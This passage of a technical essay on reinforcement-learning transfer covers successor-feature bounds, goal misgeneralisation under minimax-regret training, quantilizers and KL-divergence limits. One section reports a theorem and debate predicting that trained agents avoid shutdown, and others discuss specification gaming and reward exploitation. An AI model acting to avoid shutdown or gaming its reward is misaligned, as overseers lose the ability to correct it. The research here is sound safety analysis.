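The agent does worse if the mixed pile lies at the end of a corridor. Entering the corridor takes one step, after which the agent can either take the mixed pile or turn back. With γ = 0.99, the red policy would turn back, because four red gems one step later are worth more under its reward than three now. Its successor features for entering are therefore (3.92, 0), and those of the blue policy are (0, 3.92). With weights (1, 1), the rule assigns entering a value of 3.92, while the red and blue piles are worth 4 each. The agent stays out and earns 4, where 5.94 was possible. If it started in the corridor, it would take the mixed pile. The rule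 values each action as if the agent will follow a stored policy from the next step on, so it can miss plans that require departing from the stored policies twice in a row.

### How much return the agent can lose

Doing at least as well as the stored policies is little comfort if they are all bad at the new task. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues bounded the loss relative to the best possible policy:

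loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (d₁ + d₂ + ε).

The loss is the largest shortfall in action value over all states and actions. The other terms are:

- d₁ is the distance between the true new reward and the reward the agent uses in its calculations, which has to be a weighted sum of its features. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any state and action. If the new reward pays 1 for each green gem and the agent never counted green gems, d₁ is at least 1.
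- d₂ is the distance from the reward the agent uses to the nearest one for which it has stored an optimal policy. If the agent picks up at most one gem per step, this is the largest change in any single weight.
- ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of how much its stored policies would earn.

The proof uses two facts about rewards that never differ by more than d. Switching from one reward to the other changes the return of any fixed policy by at most d + γd + γ²d + …, which is d/(1 − γ). It changes the best possible return by at most the same amount.

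Replacing the true reward with the one the agent uses changes both the best possible return and the return of the agent's policy by at most d₁/(1 − γ) each. Under the reward it uses, the agent does at least as well as the nearest stored policy, minus at most 2ε/(1 − γ) for estimation errors. That stored policy was optimal for its own task, so by the same argument its return under the agent's reward is within 2d₂/(1 − γ) of the best possible. Adding these amounts gives the bound on the agent's total loss, 2(d₁ + d₂ + ε)/(1 − γ). *Robust Successor Features* (2026) splits the loss in a similar way for tasks that differ in both transition probabilities and rewards.

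*Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a guarantee for estimated successor features that covers all weights at once, so it still holds if someone chooses the weights after seeing the data. If every discounted count is accurate to within η, the value under any weights is accurate to within η times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In one of the paper's examples, a manager of a stock-control system could change the cost weights and re-evaluate the same restocking policy without collecting new data.

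### When the bound is empty

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound gives no information once d₁, d₂ and ε add up to 0.5. If the reward for one kind of object changes from 0 to 1 and the agent has no policy for a task closer to the new one, d₂ is 1 and the bound is twice the largest possible loss.

Barreto and colleagues suggested storing enough policies to have one near any new task. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the maximum requires d₂ to be at most 0.05. With one kind of object, policies for ten evenly spaced weights are enough, but a grid for four kinds needs 10,000 policies.

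The bound is loose because the proof allows for a changed reward at every step, while objects are usually scarce. In the corridor version of the gem example, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the reward for taking the blue pile by 4, so the bound is 200 × 4 = 800. The argument behind the count inequality gives a much tighter bound. If only the blue weight rises, by δ, a policy that was optimal before loses at most δ times the difference between the new optimal policy's blue count and its own. Here δ = 1 and no policy can collect more than four blue gems, so the loss is at most 4.

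Agents often perform well on tasks where the bound guarantees nothing. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated 3D room with five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent saw only first-person images and had one minute to pick up objects, which reappeared elsewhere once collected. After training on a few base tasks with no negative rewards, it performed well almost immediately on unseen tasks, including some with negative rewards. If a new task rewards one type of object and penalises another, and the nearest base task rewards only the first, d₂ is 1. The bound is then 2/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss for rewards between −1 and 1.

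Another experiment tested the effect of d₁ by training an agent only on tasks in which the third and fourth types of object had equal rewards. When those rewards then differed, performance fell in some cases but usually not by much.

They also pointed out that base tasks can cover every possible reward without yielding policies that cover the useful behaviour. If every base task had a negative reward instead of a positive one, their weighted sums would still include every possible task. But the optimal policy for each base task would be to stand still, which is of little use for collecting objects. They left open which policies an agent should store.

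When the reward is a weighted sum of counts, then for any weights, some corner of the set of achievable counts is optimal. An agent that has stored a policy for every corner therefore always has an optimal policy, however much the weights change. In the gem example, three policies are enough for all non-negative weights. Larger environments can have far too many corners to store a policy for each.

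Reuse can also fail during learning. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested agents that began learning with old successor features. The agents adapted quickly after a small reward change, but the old features did not help when the best policy changed drastically, because successor features predict what one particular policy will encounter and the new policy encountered different things.

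### Bounds that use the old returns

An agent that knows how much it could earn in its old tasks can get a tighter bound. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, assumed that the new reward is a sum of old rewards, each multiplied by a number that is not negative. Apart from estimation errors, they proved that

best stored policy's return ≤ best possible return ≤ sum of (multiplier × best return in that old task).

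The upper limit holds because the new optimal policy can't earn more in any old task than that task's best policy. The limit has no factor of 1/(1 − γ).

In the corridor, the new weights (1, 1) are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the best possible return is at most 4 + 4 = 8. The stored policies earn 4, so reusing one loses at most 4. Suppose the agent learns the policy for (1, 1) and is then given the weights (1, 0.8). These are 0.8 × (1, 1) plus 0.2 × (1, 0), so the upper limit is 0.8 × 5.94 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.55. The policy for the mixed pile earns 5.35, so reusing it loses at most about 0.2. If several combinations of old tasks match the new weights, a linear program finds the one with the lowest upper limit.

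Nemecek and Parr used the gap to decide when to learn a new policy. The agent divides the gap by the lower limit and learns only if the result exceeds a threshold. They tested the rule in three environments:

| Environment | Base tasks | Later tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with objects to collect | 12 | 1,573 | A threshold of 10% avoided about two thirds of new policies |
| Grid with seven types of terrain | 7 | 128 | A threshold of 1% avoided about a third |
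| Simulated arm touching targets | 12 | 286 | Storing fewer policies loosened the upper limit but barely changed the lower one |

In the first grid, their upper bound was far below the one from the 2016 theorem, but the rule left out estimation error, which the researchers assumed was low. The theorem also doesn't cover a weight that turns negative when the agent trained only on positive ones, or a kind of object that no old task rewarded.

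### Rewards combined in other ways

Some new rewards combine old ones in ways other than a weighted sum. For example, a designer might base the reward on whichever colour the agent has fewer of, to encourage balanced collections. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) proved bounds on the optimal value for a broad class of functions that combine old rewards.

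Suppose the agent has to open a door before it can choose one of the four original options. Ignoring discounting, opening the door is worth 4 in both the red and the blue task. The theorems then give the following limits on its value in combined tasks:

| New reward | Limit on the best return | True best return |
|---|---|---|
| Red plus blue | At most 8 | 6 |
| The larger of red and blue | At least 4 | 4 |
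| The smaller of red and blue | At most 4 | 3 |
| Minus red | At least −4 | 0 |

These limits come directly from the old values, but each covers only one side. The theorems also bound the other side, using the best return in an auxiliary task that measures how far the combined old values are from being correct. Finding this return exactly requires solving another reinforcement learning problem. Estimating it by dividing the largest reward in the auxiliary task by 1 − γ takes less computation, but brings back the factor that Nemecek and Parr avoided.

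Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the regret of an agent that always takes the action with the highest combined value. This regret can be large. In the corridor, adding the red and blue values makes entering worth 7.84 and taking either coloured pile worth 4, so the agent enters. Once it is inside, turning back is worth 3.96 + 3.96 = 7.92 and the mixed pile only 6, so it turns back. It repeats this loop and never collects a gem. The sum includes the value of both four red gems and four blue ones, but no policy can collect both. Generalised policy improvement avoids this problem because each of its values comes from a policy that the agent could follow.

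The researchers tested whether the limits aid learning in a 6-by-6 grid, over 50 trials. One old task had rewards along the left side and the other along the bottom, and the new task gave the larger of the two rewards. Correcting the learned values only when the agent acted gave high returns, but the values kept violating the limits long after performance had levelled off. A high return is therefore weak evidence that an agent's value estimates are accurate enough to give a small ε.

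### Ruling out actions before learning

Upper and lower limits on an action's value can also show that the action is not worth trying. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Vora and Zhang, 2025) introduced Q-Manipulation, which removes an action in a state if its upper limit is below another action's lower limit.

One version of the method uses the best and worst possible returns in the old tasks to bound the best return in a new task whose reward is the sum of the old ones. The upper limit is the sum of the best returns. The lower limit is the best return in one old task plus the worst returns in the others. The agent then tightens both limits using a list of the states that each action can lead to, without their probabilities. It assumes the most favourable next state for the upper limit and the least favourable for the lower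 limit.

In the corridor, the red and blue piles have upper limits of 4. Entering starts with a lower limit of 3.92 and leads to a place where the mixed pile is worth exactly 6. One update raises the lower limit for entering to 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, which is above 4 and so rules out both coloured piles. Further updates rule out turning back. The agent earns 5.94, compared with 4 under generalised policy improvement.

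Vora and Zhang proved that the method never removes an optimal action if the starting limits are correct. Their 2026 journal version also requires the list of possible next states to be accurate. Removing actions also reduces a known upper bound on the data needed for learning, which grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. Halving the actions in every state cuts that bound to a quarter or less, but this doesn't prove that every learning run will be faster.

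The experiments tested Q-Manipulation over 30 runs in three small environments (a grid with dollars and euros, a racetrack and a frozen lake), mostly with target behaviour very different from the old behaviour. The version that starts from the old returns learned much faster than both an ordinary learner and an agent that started with values from generalised policy improvement. That second agent did especially badly on the racetrack and the lake, though it eventually found the best policy. Q-Manipulation's advantage shrank as each action could lead to more states, because the gap between the best and worst cases widened.

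When every action had only one possible outcome, the method found the best policy without any learning. But in that case the list of next states is a complete model of the environment, so the agent is in effect replanning. A practical drawback is that finding the worst possible return may involve learning to behave as badly as possible. Vora and Zhang's example is a car learning to hit obstacles.

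### Return is not the same as counts

All of these theorems limit how much return the agent can lose, but they don't determine what it picks up. By the count inequality, an optimal agent never collects fewer blue gems on average when their weight rises, but an agent that uses generalised policy improvement can collect fewer. Suppose an agent may take only one pile and there is no discounting. The room it starts in has a pile of three red and two blue gems, and a door leads to a second room with the red, blue and mixed piles. The agent has stored optimal policies for red gems alone and blue gems alone. Each policy goes through the door and collects four gems of its colour.

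With weights (1, 0.4), the first pile is worth 3.8 and going through the door seems to be worth 4, so the agent goes through. It then finds that the mixed pile is worth 4.2 and takes it, collecting three blue gems. With weights (1, 0.6), the first pile is worth 4.2 and going through the door still seems to be worth 4, so the agent takes the first pile and collects only two blue gems.

The count inequality does hold if the agent uses exact counts to pick the best stored policy at the start and keeps to it, because it is then optimising over a fixed list of possible counts. The successor features give those counts in advance, or discounted versions of them if γ is below 1. Switching between policies creates a new policy whose counts aren't stored, so someone would have to estimate them separately. A designer who wants predictable counts may therefore prefer an agent that doesn't switch, even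 if it earns less reward.

*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) offers a way to track counts without fixing a list of policies. For each state, it describes the range of feature totals that the agent could achieve from there under any policy. If the features are gem counts, this range is the discounted achievable set for that state. Combined with a bound on regret, it would give upper and lower limits on each discounted count, but the paper's algorithms are for small, known environments.

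## Proofs for frozen policies

A frozen policy's expected counts stay the same when only the reward weights change. If the layout or the starting state changes as well, predicting the counts requires a link between the training situations and the new ones. A high training return provides such a link, but only for situations that came up often enough in training to affect the return.

### What a high training return rules out

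Many training environments consist of levels, which are different layouts of the same game. Suppose each level has two doors, with a red gem behind one and a lamp above that door. The agent may open one door. In 99% of training levels, the gem is behind the left door. An agent that follows the lamp collects 1 gem per level, and an agent that ignores the lamp and always goes left collects 0.99 on average. Ignoring the true goal therefore reduces the average by only 0.01 in training. If the gem is behind the right door in every level after transfer, the reduction is 1, because the second agent never finds a gem.

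Let ε be a policy's average regret in training and α the share of training levels with the gem on the right. Regret is never negative, so those levels contribute at most ε to the average, and the average regret within them is at most ε/α. With α = 0.01, a training regret of 0.001 guarantees that the policy misses at most 0.1 gems per right-hand level on average. At a training regret of 0.01, the bound rises to one gem per level, which guarantees nothing. If α is 0, even a perfect training score gives no guarantee for right-hand levels.

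The argument extends to any change in the mix of levels. If no level is more than k times as common after transfer as in training, the policy's average regret grows by at most a factor of k. In the door example, k is 100.

### Two theorems about training objectives

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved two theorems about which training objectives allow goal misgeneralisation. In their set-up the reward function stays the same and the mix of levels changes. The policy can see which level it is in, and returns lie between 0 and 1. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal and classify levels by whether the two come apart:

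- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy goal optimally.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal.

If the proxy goal is to open the left door, levels with the gem on the left are non-distinguishing, and levels with the gem on the right are C-distinguishing for every C below 1.

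A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in the training mix to β in the deployment mix. All other levels in both mixes are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

The first theorem is about the usual objective of maximising expected return over the training mix. Real training only gets close to the maximum, so the theorem covers policies within ε of it. If α is at most ε, some such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return for the true goal.

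The proof constructs this policy to be optimal for the proxy goal in every level. Its behavior is bad for the true goal in the distinguishing levels and optimal for it in all others. Its training regret is at most 1 in a share α of the levels and 0 in the rest, so its average regret is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

The theorem shows that a misgeneralising policy can pass the training test, but not that training will produce one. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm, the network and how the agent perceives the level.

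The second theorem is about minimax regret. For each policy, an adversary picks the mix of levels that maximizes the policy's expected regret, and training aims to minimize this worst-case regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its regret in deployment is at most ε, whatever α and β are.

The proof takes two steps:

1. The policy sees the level, so a single policy can act optimally in all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and the trained policy's worst-case regret is at most ε.
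2. The deployment mix is one of the mixes that the adversary could have picked, so the policy's regret there is no higher.

If the agent in the door example always goes left, the adversary would choose only right-hand levels, where the agent's regret is 1. The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so designers don't need to know which wrong goals an agent might learn. If the adversary is imperfect but always gets within η of the highest regret, the bound becomes ε + η. The researchers also proved conversely that any policy that is ε-optimal for every possible mix of levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Designers who want protection against every mix therefore need a policy that meets this regret bound, whatever training method they use.

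However, the theorem's conclusion is close to its assumption that training has already reduced the regret to ε in every level, including those the agent will meet later. This assumption holds only if the training process can produce those levels and the reward is correct in them.

The theorem does give a guarantee about counts if the reward is 1 per red gem. The agent then collects within ε of the largest possible number of red gems in every level (discounted, since the theorem uses discounted returns). This guarantee doesn't directly limit the number of blue gems, which matters if they gain value later. In a level with the four options from the first section, a regret of at most 0.5 allows at most 1.5 blue gems, because collecting more blue gems means collecting fewer red ones. In a level where the agent can collect blue gems without giving up any red ones, it could collect any number of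 them.

### A mouse in a maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. They generated distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels separately so they could vary the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For comparison, they also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. The classification was approximate because some levels were unsolvable. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the hardest maze, and then tested it on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

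The standard method was domain randomisation, which draws training levels from a fixed mix. Two other methods approximate minimax regret:

- PLR⊥ stores up to 4,096 levels with high estimated regret, and trains the agent on levels from this store.
- ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels, such as moving walls, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could copy and vary distinguishing levels but couldn't make one out of a non-distinguishing level.

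Both methods need an estimate of regret. The researchers compared calculating the best possible return exactly with approximating it by the highest return the agent has achieved in the level.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
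| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, domain randomisation produced agents that did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. In the first maze, every regret-based method learned the true goal with a share of 1%. ACCEL with exact regret learned it in all three mazes for every non-zero share, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Regret-based training took roughly twice as long, because the agent also has to play levels used only to update the store.

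More training steps helped domain randomisation a little. In the dish maze, a share of 0.1% was too low at 200 million steps, but the agent gradually learned the true goal as training continued. This fits the first theorem, since longer training reduces ε. With even smaller shares, domain randomisation did worse with 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did with 200 million.

The agent's perception also affected how often it misgeneralised. In the main experiments, its input represented the dish six times and the cheese once. When the input represented each once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. The training mix and the reward were the same in both cases, so the theorem allowed misgeneralisation in both, but repeating the dish signal made it much more common.

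Most of the regret-based methods failed to find the minimax policy when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold, because an adversary can't replay levels it has never encountered. At a share of 0, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese.

In the keys and chests maze, ACCEL with the cruder regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels there have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely achieves a high return by luck. The estimate of the best possible return is then too low, which makes the regret estimate too low, so the adversary neglects these levels.

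The researchers also tried the cheese in 122 different places in one maze layout. Some agents had blind spots, places where they reliably failed to get the cheese. The second theorem requires low regret in every level, so its guarantee is useless for an agent with even one blind spot.

An adversary that minimises return doesn't work, because it can choose levels that no agent can solve. In a test in the first maze, with most training mixes, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with 18% of those from the non-distinguishing generator. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Maximising regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an unsolvable level.

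### When the policy cannot see which environment it is in

If nobody installs a lamp in the door example, the agent can't tell where the gem is. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses a side by coin toss, and its worst-case regret is 0.5. If the gem is on the left in every deployment level, this policy collects half a gem on average, while always going left would collect one. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound. They add to ε the difference between the lowest possible worst-case regret (0.5 here) and the lowest possible regret under the deployment mix (0 here).

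A frozen policy that doesn't see the new reward is in a similar position. Suppose the reward weights in the original gem example are (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The red and blue options each return 2 on average and the mixed option returns 3, so the mixed option is the best single choice. An agent that saw the weights, however, could earn 4 every time.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, studied the difference between the best single policy and the best policy for each environment. Their agent trains in environments drawn at random from a distribution, then acts in another environment from the same distribution without further learning. The environments may differ in both dynamics and rewards. They proved that training can get the agent close to the best single policy on average, but not always close to the best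 policy for each environment, because two environments may call for opposite actions.

Their algorithm for the first task works as follows:

1. Sample a set of training environments and build a model of each from experience.
2. Estimate the return of every policy in each model, with a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried.
3. Run the policy with the highest average estimate once in every sampled environment, and update the models.
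4. Repeat many times, and return one of the policies used along the way, chosen at random.

With probability at least 2/3, the result is within ε of the best single policy on average over the distribution. Repeating the whole procedure and keeping the best result raises this probability as high as desired.

The number of training environments required grows with 1/ε² and depends on how many meaningfully different policies there are, but not on how many environments are possible. If a policy can be any table of action probabilities, the requirement is roughly (steps × states × actions)/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1 (where 1 is the highest possible total reward), this comes to 400,000 environments. For a smooth policy with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, the number of parameters replaces steps × states × actions in the formula.

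This average-case guarantee doesn't protect a designer who cares about one particular deployment. In the gem example, the mixed option meets the guarantee perfectly but scores 3 instead of 4 at a site that rewards only red gems. Rare environments also have little influence on the average, just as right-hand levels did in training. Ye and colleagues conclude that when a large regret would be unacceptable, training in an environment close to the target is better than relying on a diverse collection.

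### When deployment differs from training

The result of Ye and colleagues requires deployment to follow the same distribution as training. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, ICML, 2026) bounds the effect of differences between training and deployment in starting states, dynamics or rewards.

They define the loss from an action as the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen one, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. They call the sum of the expected losses over an episode in deployment the expected rational value risk. This is the policy's regret in deployment. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the best possible value from the next state, so the values of later states cancel in the sum, leaving the best possible return minus the actual return.

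The theorem limits the difference between this regret and a similar average loss over the states visited in training. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is the sum of several terms:

- Two terms grow with the distance between the starting states in training and deployment and with the distance between the dynamics. They measure distance by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
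- One term grows with the flexibility of the set of value functions.
- A sampling term shrinks as the number of training episodes grows. With H = 10 and a million episodes, it is about 1.1 for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.
- One term accounts for changes in the policy during training, and doesn't shrink with more episodes.
- If the reward for any state and action changes by at most φ, there is a further term of H(H + 1)φ.

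For a ten-step episode, a reward change of 0.1 adds 11 to the limit, although no policy's regret can exceed 10. The limit therefore gives no information about deployment, even if nothing else changes. The argument behind the bound for reused policies gives a tighter limit on the rise in regret, 2Hφ, which is 2 here.

The term for changes in the policy during training is also large. With four actions and ten steps, it is about 33 times a constant that measures how strongly the average value of the states visited depends on the policy. Unless that constant is below 0.3, this term alone exceeds 10. The proof assumes that the policy changes very little from one episode to the next, and adds up these changes over all of training. For four actions, this gives a limit of 1.67 on the total variation distance between the early and late policies. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so using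 1 would give a tighter limit without the assumption.

Qian and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions on two standard small tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. During training but not deployment, the environment replaced a share of the agent's actions with random ones. The gap between training and deployment widened as this share rose from 0% to 70%. At 10%, a penalty on large network weights reduced the gap in Taxi from 35 to 15 at its best setting, and in Cliff Walking from 207 to 150. Two of the five penalty settings made almost no difference in Cliff Walking. These experiments changed the dynamics but not the reward, so they don't test the reward term.

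### Goals compatible with training

A bound based on training return can't cover situations that have no counterpart in training. One way to prove something about these situations is to assume something about what the agent learned. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that the agent learned a goal and that training picked it at random from the training-compatible goal set.

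A goal here is a list of rewards, one for each state. It belongs to the set if it makes the trained agent's action the best one in every state visited during training. For example, if the coin in the game CoinRun is always at the end of the level during training, reaching the coin and reaching the end both belong to the set.

Their theorem concerns an agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. Shutdown leads to a final state where the agent receives the reward once, while other actions lead to states that the agent can revisit indefinitely. The theorem assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent can't return to any state from training.

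The proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, shutdown gives a one-time reward of 10, and the agent can stay forever in any of three rooms for a reward of 0.05 per step. Staying in a room is worth 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the agent chooses shutdown. If we swap the reward for shutdown with that of any one room, staying in that room is worth 1,000 and shutdown only 0.05. So for each goal that favours shutdown, three others with the same rewards in different places favour staying on.

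With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 75% for three states and 99% for 99 states. A state counts toward n if the agent can make more than one discounted visit to it. With a discount factor of 0.5, a state the agent reaches on the second step and revisits every two steps gets only 0.67 discounted visits, so it doesn't count.

The swapped goals must also fit the agent's behaviour in training. They do if the agent can't reach the new states from the training states, for example because the two sets of states belong to different levels. But if an action that the agent passed up in training leads to one of the three rooms, a reward of 10 per step there would have made that action the best, and the swapped goal would no longer fit.

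The theorem can't predict how many gems the agent will pick up. Rewards belong to states, not to kinds of object, so if one new room has red gems and another has blue gems, swapping the two rooms' rewards gives another compatible goal. The assumptions therefore give no reason to expect the agent to favour one colour over the other, however many red gems it collected in training.

Alex Turner, who co-wrote an earlier theorem that the proof relies on, objected that trained agents may not maximise any fixed reward function and may instead learn a collection of tendencies. Turner pointed to agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, they tended to go to that corner and look for cheese there. Most goals compatible with their training wouldn't produce this behaviour, because those goals can assign any rewards to states in new mazes.

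Krakovna agreed that learning a compatible goal is "a strong assumption that might not hold", and added that the result was for standard reinforcement learning, not large language models. In reply to the maze example, Krakovna argued that the set can be used to predict that an agent will avoid shutdown, even if it predicts little else. Another participant noted that the agent doesn't need to store a reward function, as long as it behaves as if it were maximising one.

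This last point answers the objection that networks may contain no explicit reward function, but the theorem's fraction n/(n + 1) is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of the swapped goals. The maze agents suggest that training strongly favours some goals over others. If so, the true probability of avoiding shutdown could be higher or lower.

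## Proofs that hold whatever the reward is

A designer can restrict what an agent may do without knowing which goal it has learned or which reward it will face. Some restrictions provably limit how often the agent does certain things under every possible reward, because the proofs don't use the reward. The proofs instead rely on things like a base policy, a model of the environment or a person the agent can ask. The restrictions can also lower the agent's return, since it may have to pass up the best option.

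### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the options of a base policy by expected return and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under the base policy. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what the base policy would do, and with q = 1 it copies the base policy.

Quantilizing divides the probability of each option in the best fraction by q and rules out the rest. (An option on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) So for every option,

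probability under the quantilizer ≤ probability under the base policy / q.

Multiplying both sides by the number of blue gems in each option, which is never negative, and adding up over the options gives

expected blue count of the quantilizer ≤ expected blue count of the base policy / q.

If the base policy takes 0.06 blue gems per episode and q is 0.1, the quantilizer takes at most 0.6 per episode on average. The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the limit is the same whether the reward for each blue gem is zero or a million.

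In the gem example, suppose the base policy takes the red option half the time, the mixed option 2% of the time and the empty option otherwise. It then collects 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 blue gems on average. Under weights (1, 1) the quantilizer prefers the mixed option and reaches its limit exactly:

| q | Blue gems (equal to the limit) | Return (best possible: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 4.08 |
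| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 6 |

At q = 0.1, the restriction lowers the return by 1.6. The size of this reduction depends on how often the base policy already does something good. A quantilizer can never take the blue option here because this base policy never does.

The limit is useful mainly for things the base policy rarely does. The same base policy averages 2.06 red gems, so the limit is 20.6, which rules out nothing because no policy can collect more than 4. For things the base policy nearly always does, the limit is more useful when applied to failures, such as missed gems. If a base policy collects 3.95 of 4 available gems on average, it misses 0.05, so a 0.1-quantilizer misses at most 0.5 on average.

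Taylor's main concern was harm that the designer forgot to include in the reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the base policy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other strategy has a better guarantee. The designer can't rule out that all the harm comes from the option whose probability rose the most, and a quantilizer earns the highest return possible for any given limit on that rise.

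This argument fails if the part missing from the reward can be good as well as bad. Suppose the base policy breaks a vase in 1% of episodes, losing 100 each time, and repairs one in another 1%, gaining 100 each time. Its average hidden loss is 0, yet a 0.1-quantilizer could break a vase in 10% of episodes and repair none, for an average loss of 10. Carey proved that if the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only an agent that imitates the base policy exactly keeps any guarantee.

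Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations in three games where the reward given to the agent differed from the intended one. In all three, they did better at the intended task than an agent that maximised the given reward. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball. The theorem gave a guarantee only in pinball. The quantilizers there were neural networks trained on samples, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

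In tasks with many steps, the agent has to quantilize whole episodes, because picking from the best tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as under the base policy. One solution is to add a constraint to the linear program over occupancy measures, so that the agent takes each action in each state at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. The same limit as before then applies to every expected count.

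A simpler method is to draw ten plans from the base policy, each covering a full episode, and carry out the best one. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so its probability rises at most tenfold. In the gem example, this agent collects 0.55 blue gems and earns 4.36. The method needs samples from the base policy and a way to predict the return of each plan.

The base policy's count of blue gems may change when the layout changes. A limit of 0.6 in the training environment does not apply to a new site where the base policy would take 2 blue gems instead of 0.06, so someone has to measure or bound the base policy's count there.

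### Limits on divergence

Designers more often keep an agent close to its base policy by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is

KL = sum over options of (agent's probability) × ln(agent's probability / base policy's probability).

It is zero if the two policies are the same and infinite if the agent might do something the base policy never does. It is measured in nats.

A limit on the KL divergence also limits expected counts. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of probability that moves (the total variation distance) is at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 0.02, this is √0.01 = 0.1. If no episode has more than 4 gems, moving a tenth of the probability changes the expected count by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The expected number of blue gems, which is 0.06 under the base policy, can therefore rise to at most 0.46, whatever the reward is.

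Pinsker's inequality does not account for how rarely the base policy takes blue gems. An exact calculation for the base policy above gives a limit of 0.16. Such a tight budget severely limits the return. Under weights (1, 1), the best return within the budget is 2.53, compared with 2.12 for the base policy and 6 without restrictions. The formula soon becomes useless with looser budgets, since at a divergence of 2 it no longer rules out taking all four gems.

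A quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee against rare disasters than a KL limit of the same size. The KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer from its base policy is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. If the base policy causes a disaster in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, the quantilizer causes one in at most 1 of every 100. An agent with a KL limit of 2.3 could cause one in 43% of episodes, because KL divergence averages the log probability ratio over episodes, and the agent can stay within the limit while making one rare event much more likely.

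Instead of fixing a budget, many designers penalize the return by β times the divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. This policy multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by exp(return/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. The resulting limit does depend on the reward. With β = 1 and weights (1, 1), the gem agent collects 0.68 blue gems on average. If both weights rise to 10, it takes the mixed option almost every time and collects 3.

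A fixed divergence budget may not control a quantity that has no maximum. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a measured reward above t is 1/t², so the chance of a reward above a million is 10^−12. Raising that chance to 0.001 uses a divergence of just under 0.02 and adds about 2,000 to the expected reward, though the agent behaves as before 99.9% of the time. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed like this, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the divergence penalty makes the best policy as useful as desired. The learned reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. Gem counts have a maximum, so this problem does not affect the limit of 0.4.

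### When the base policy is an imitation

The base policy is often a model that predicts what trusted people would do, as in language model training. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that limiting an agent's divergence from such a model may not keep its behavior close to what those people would actually do.

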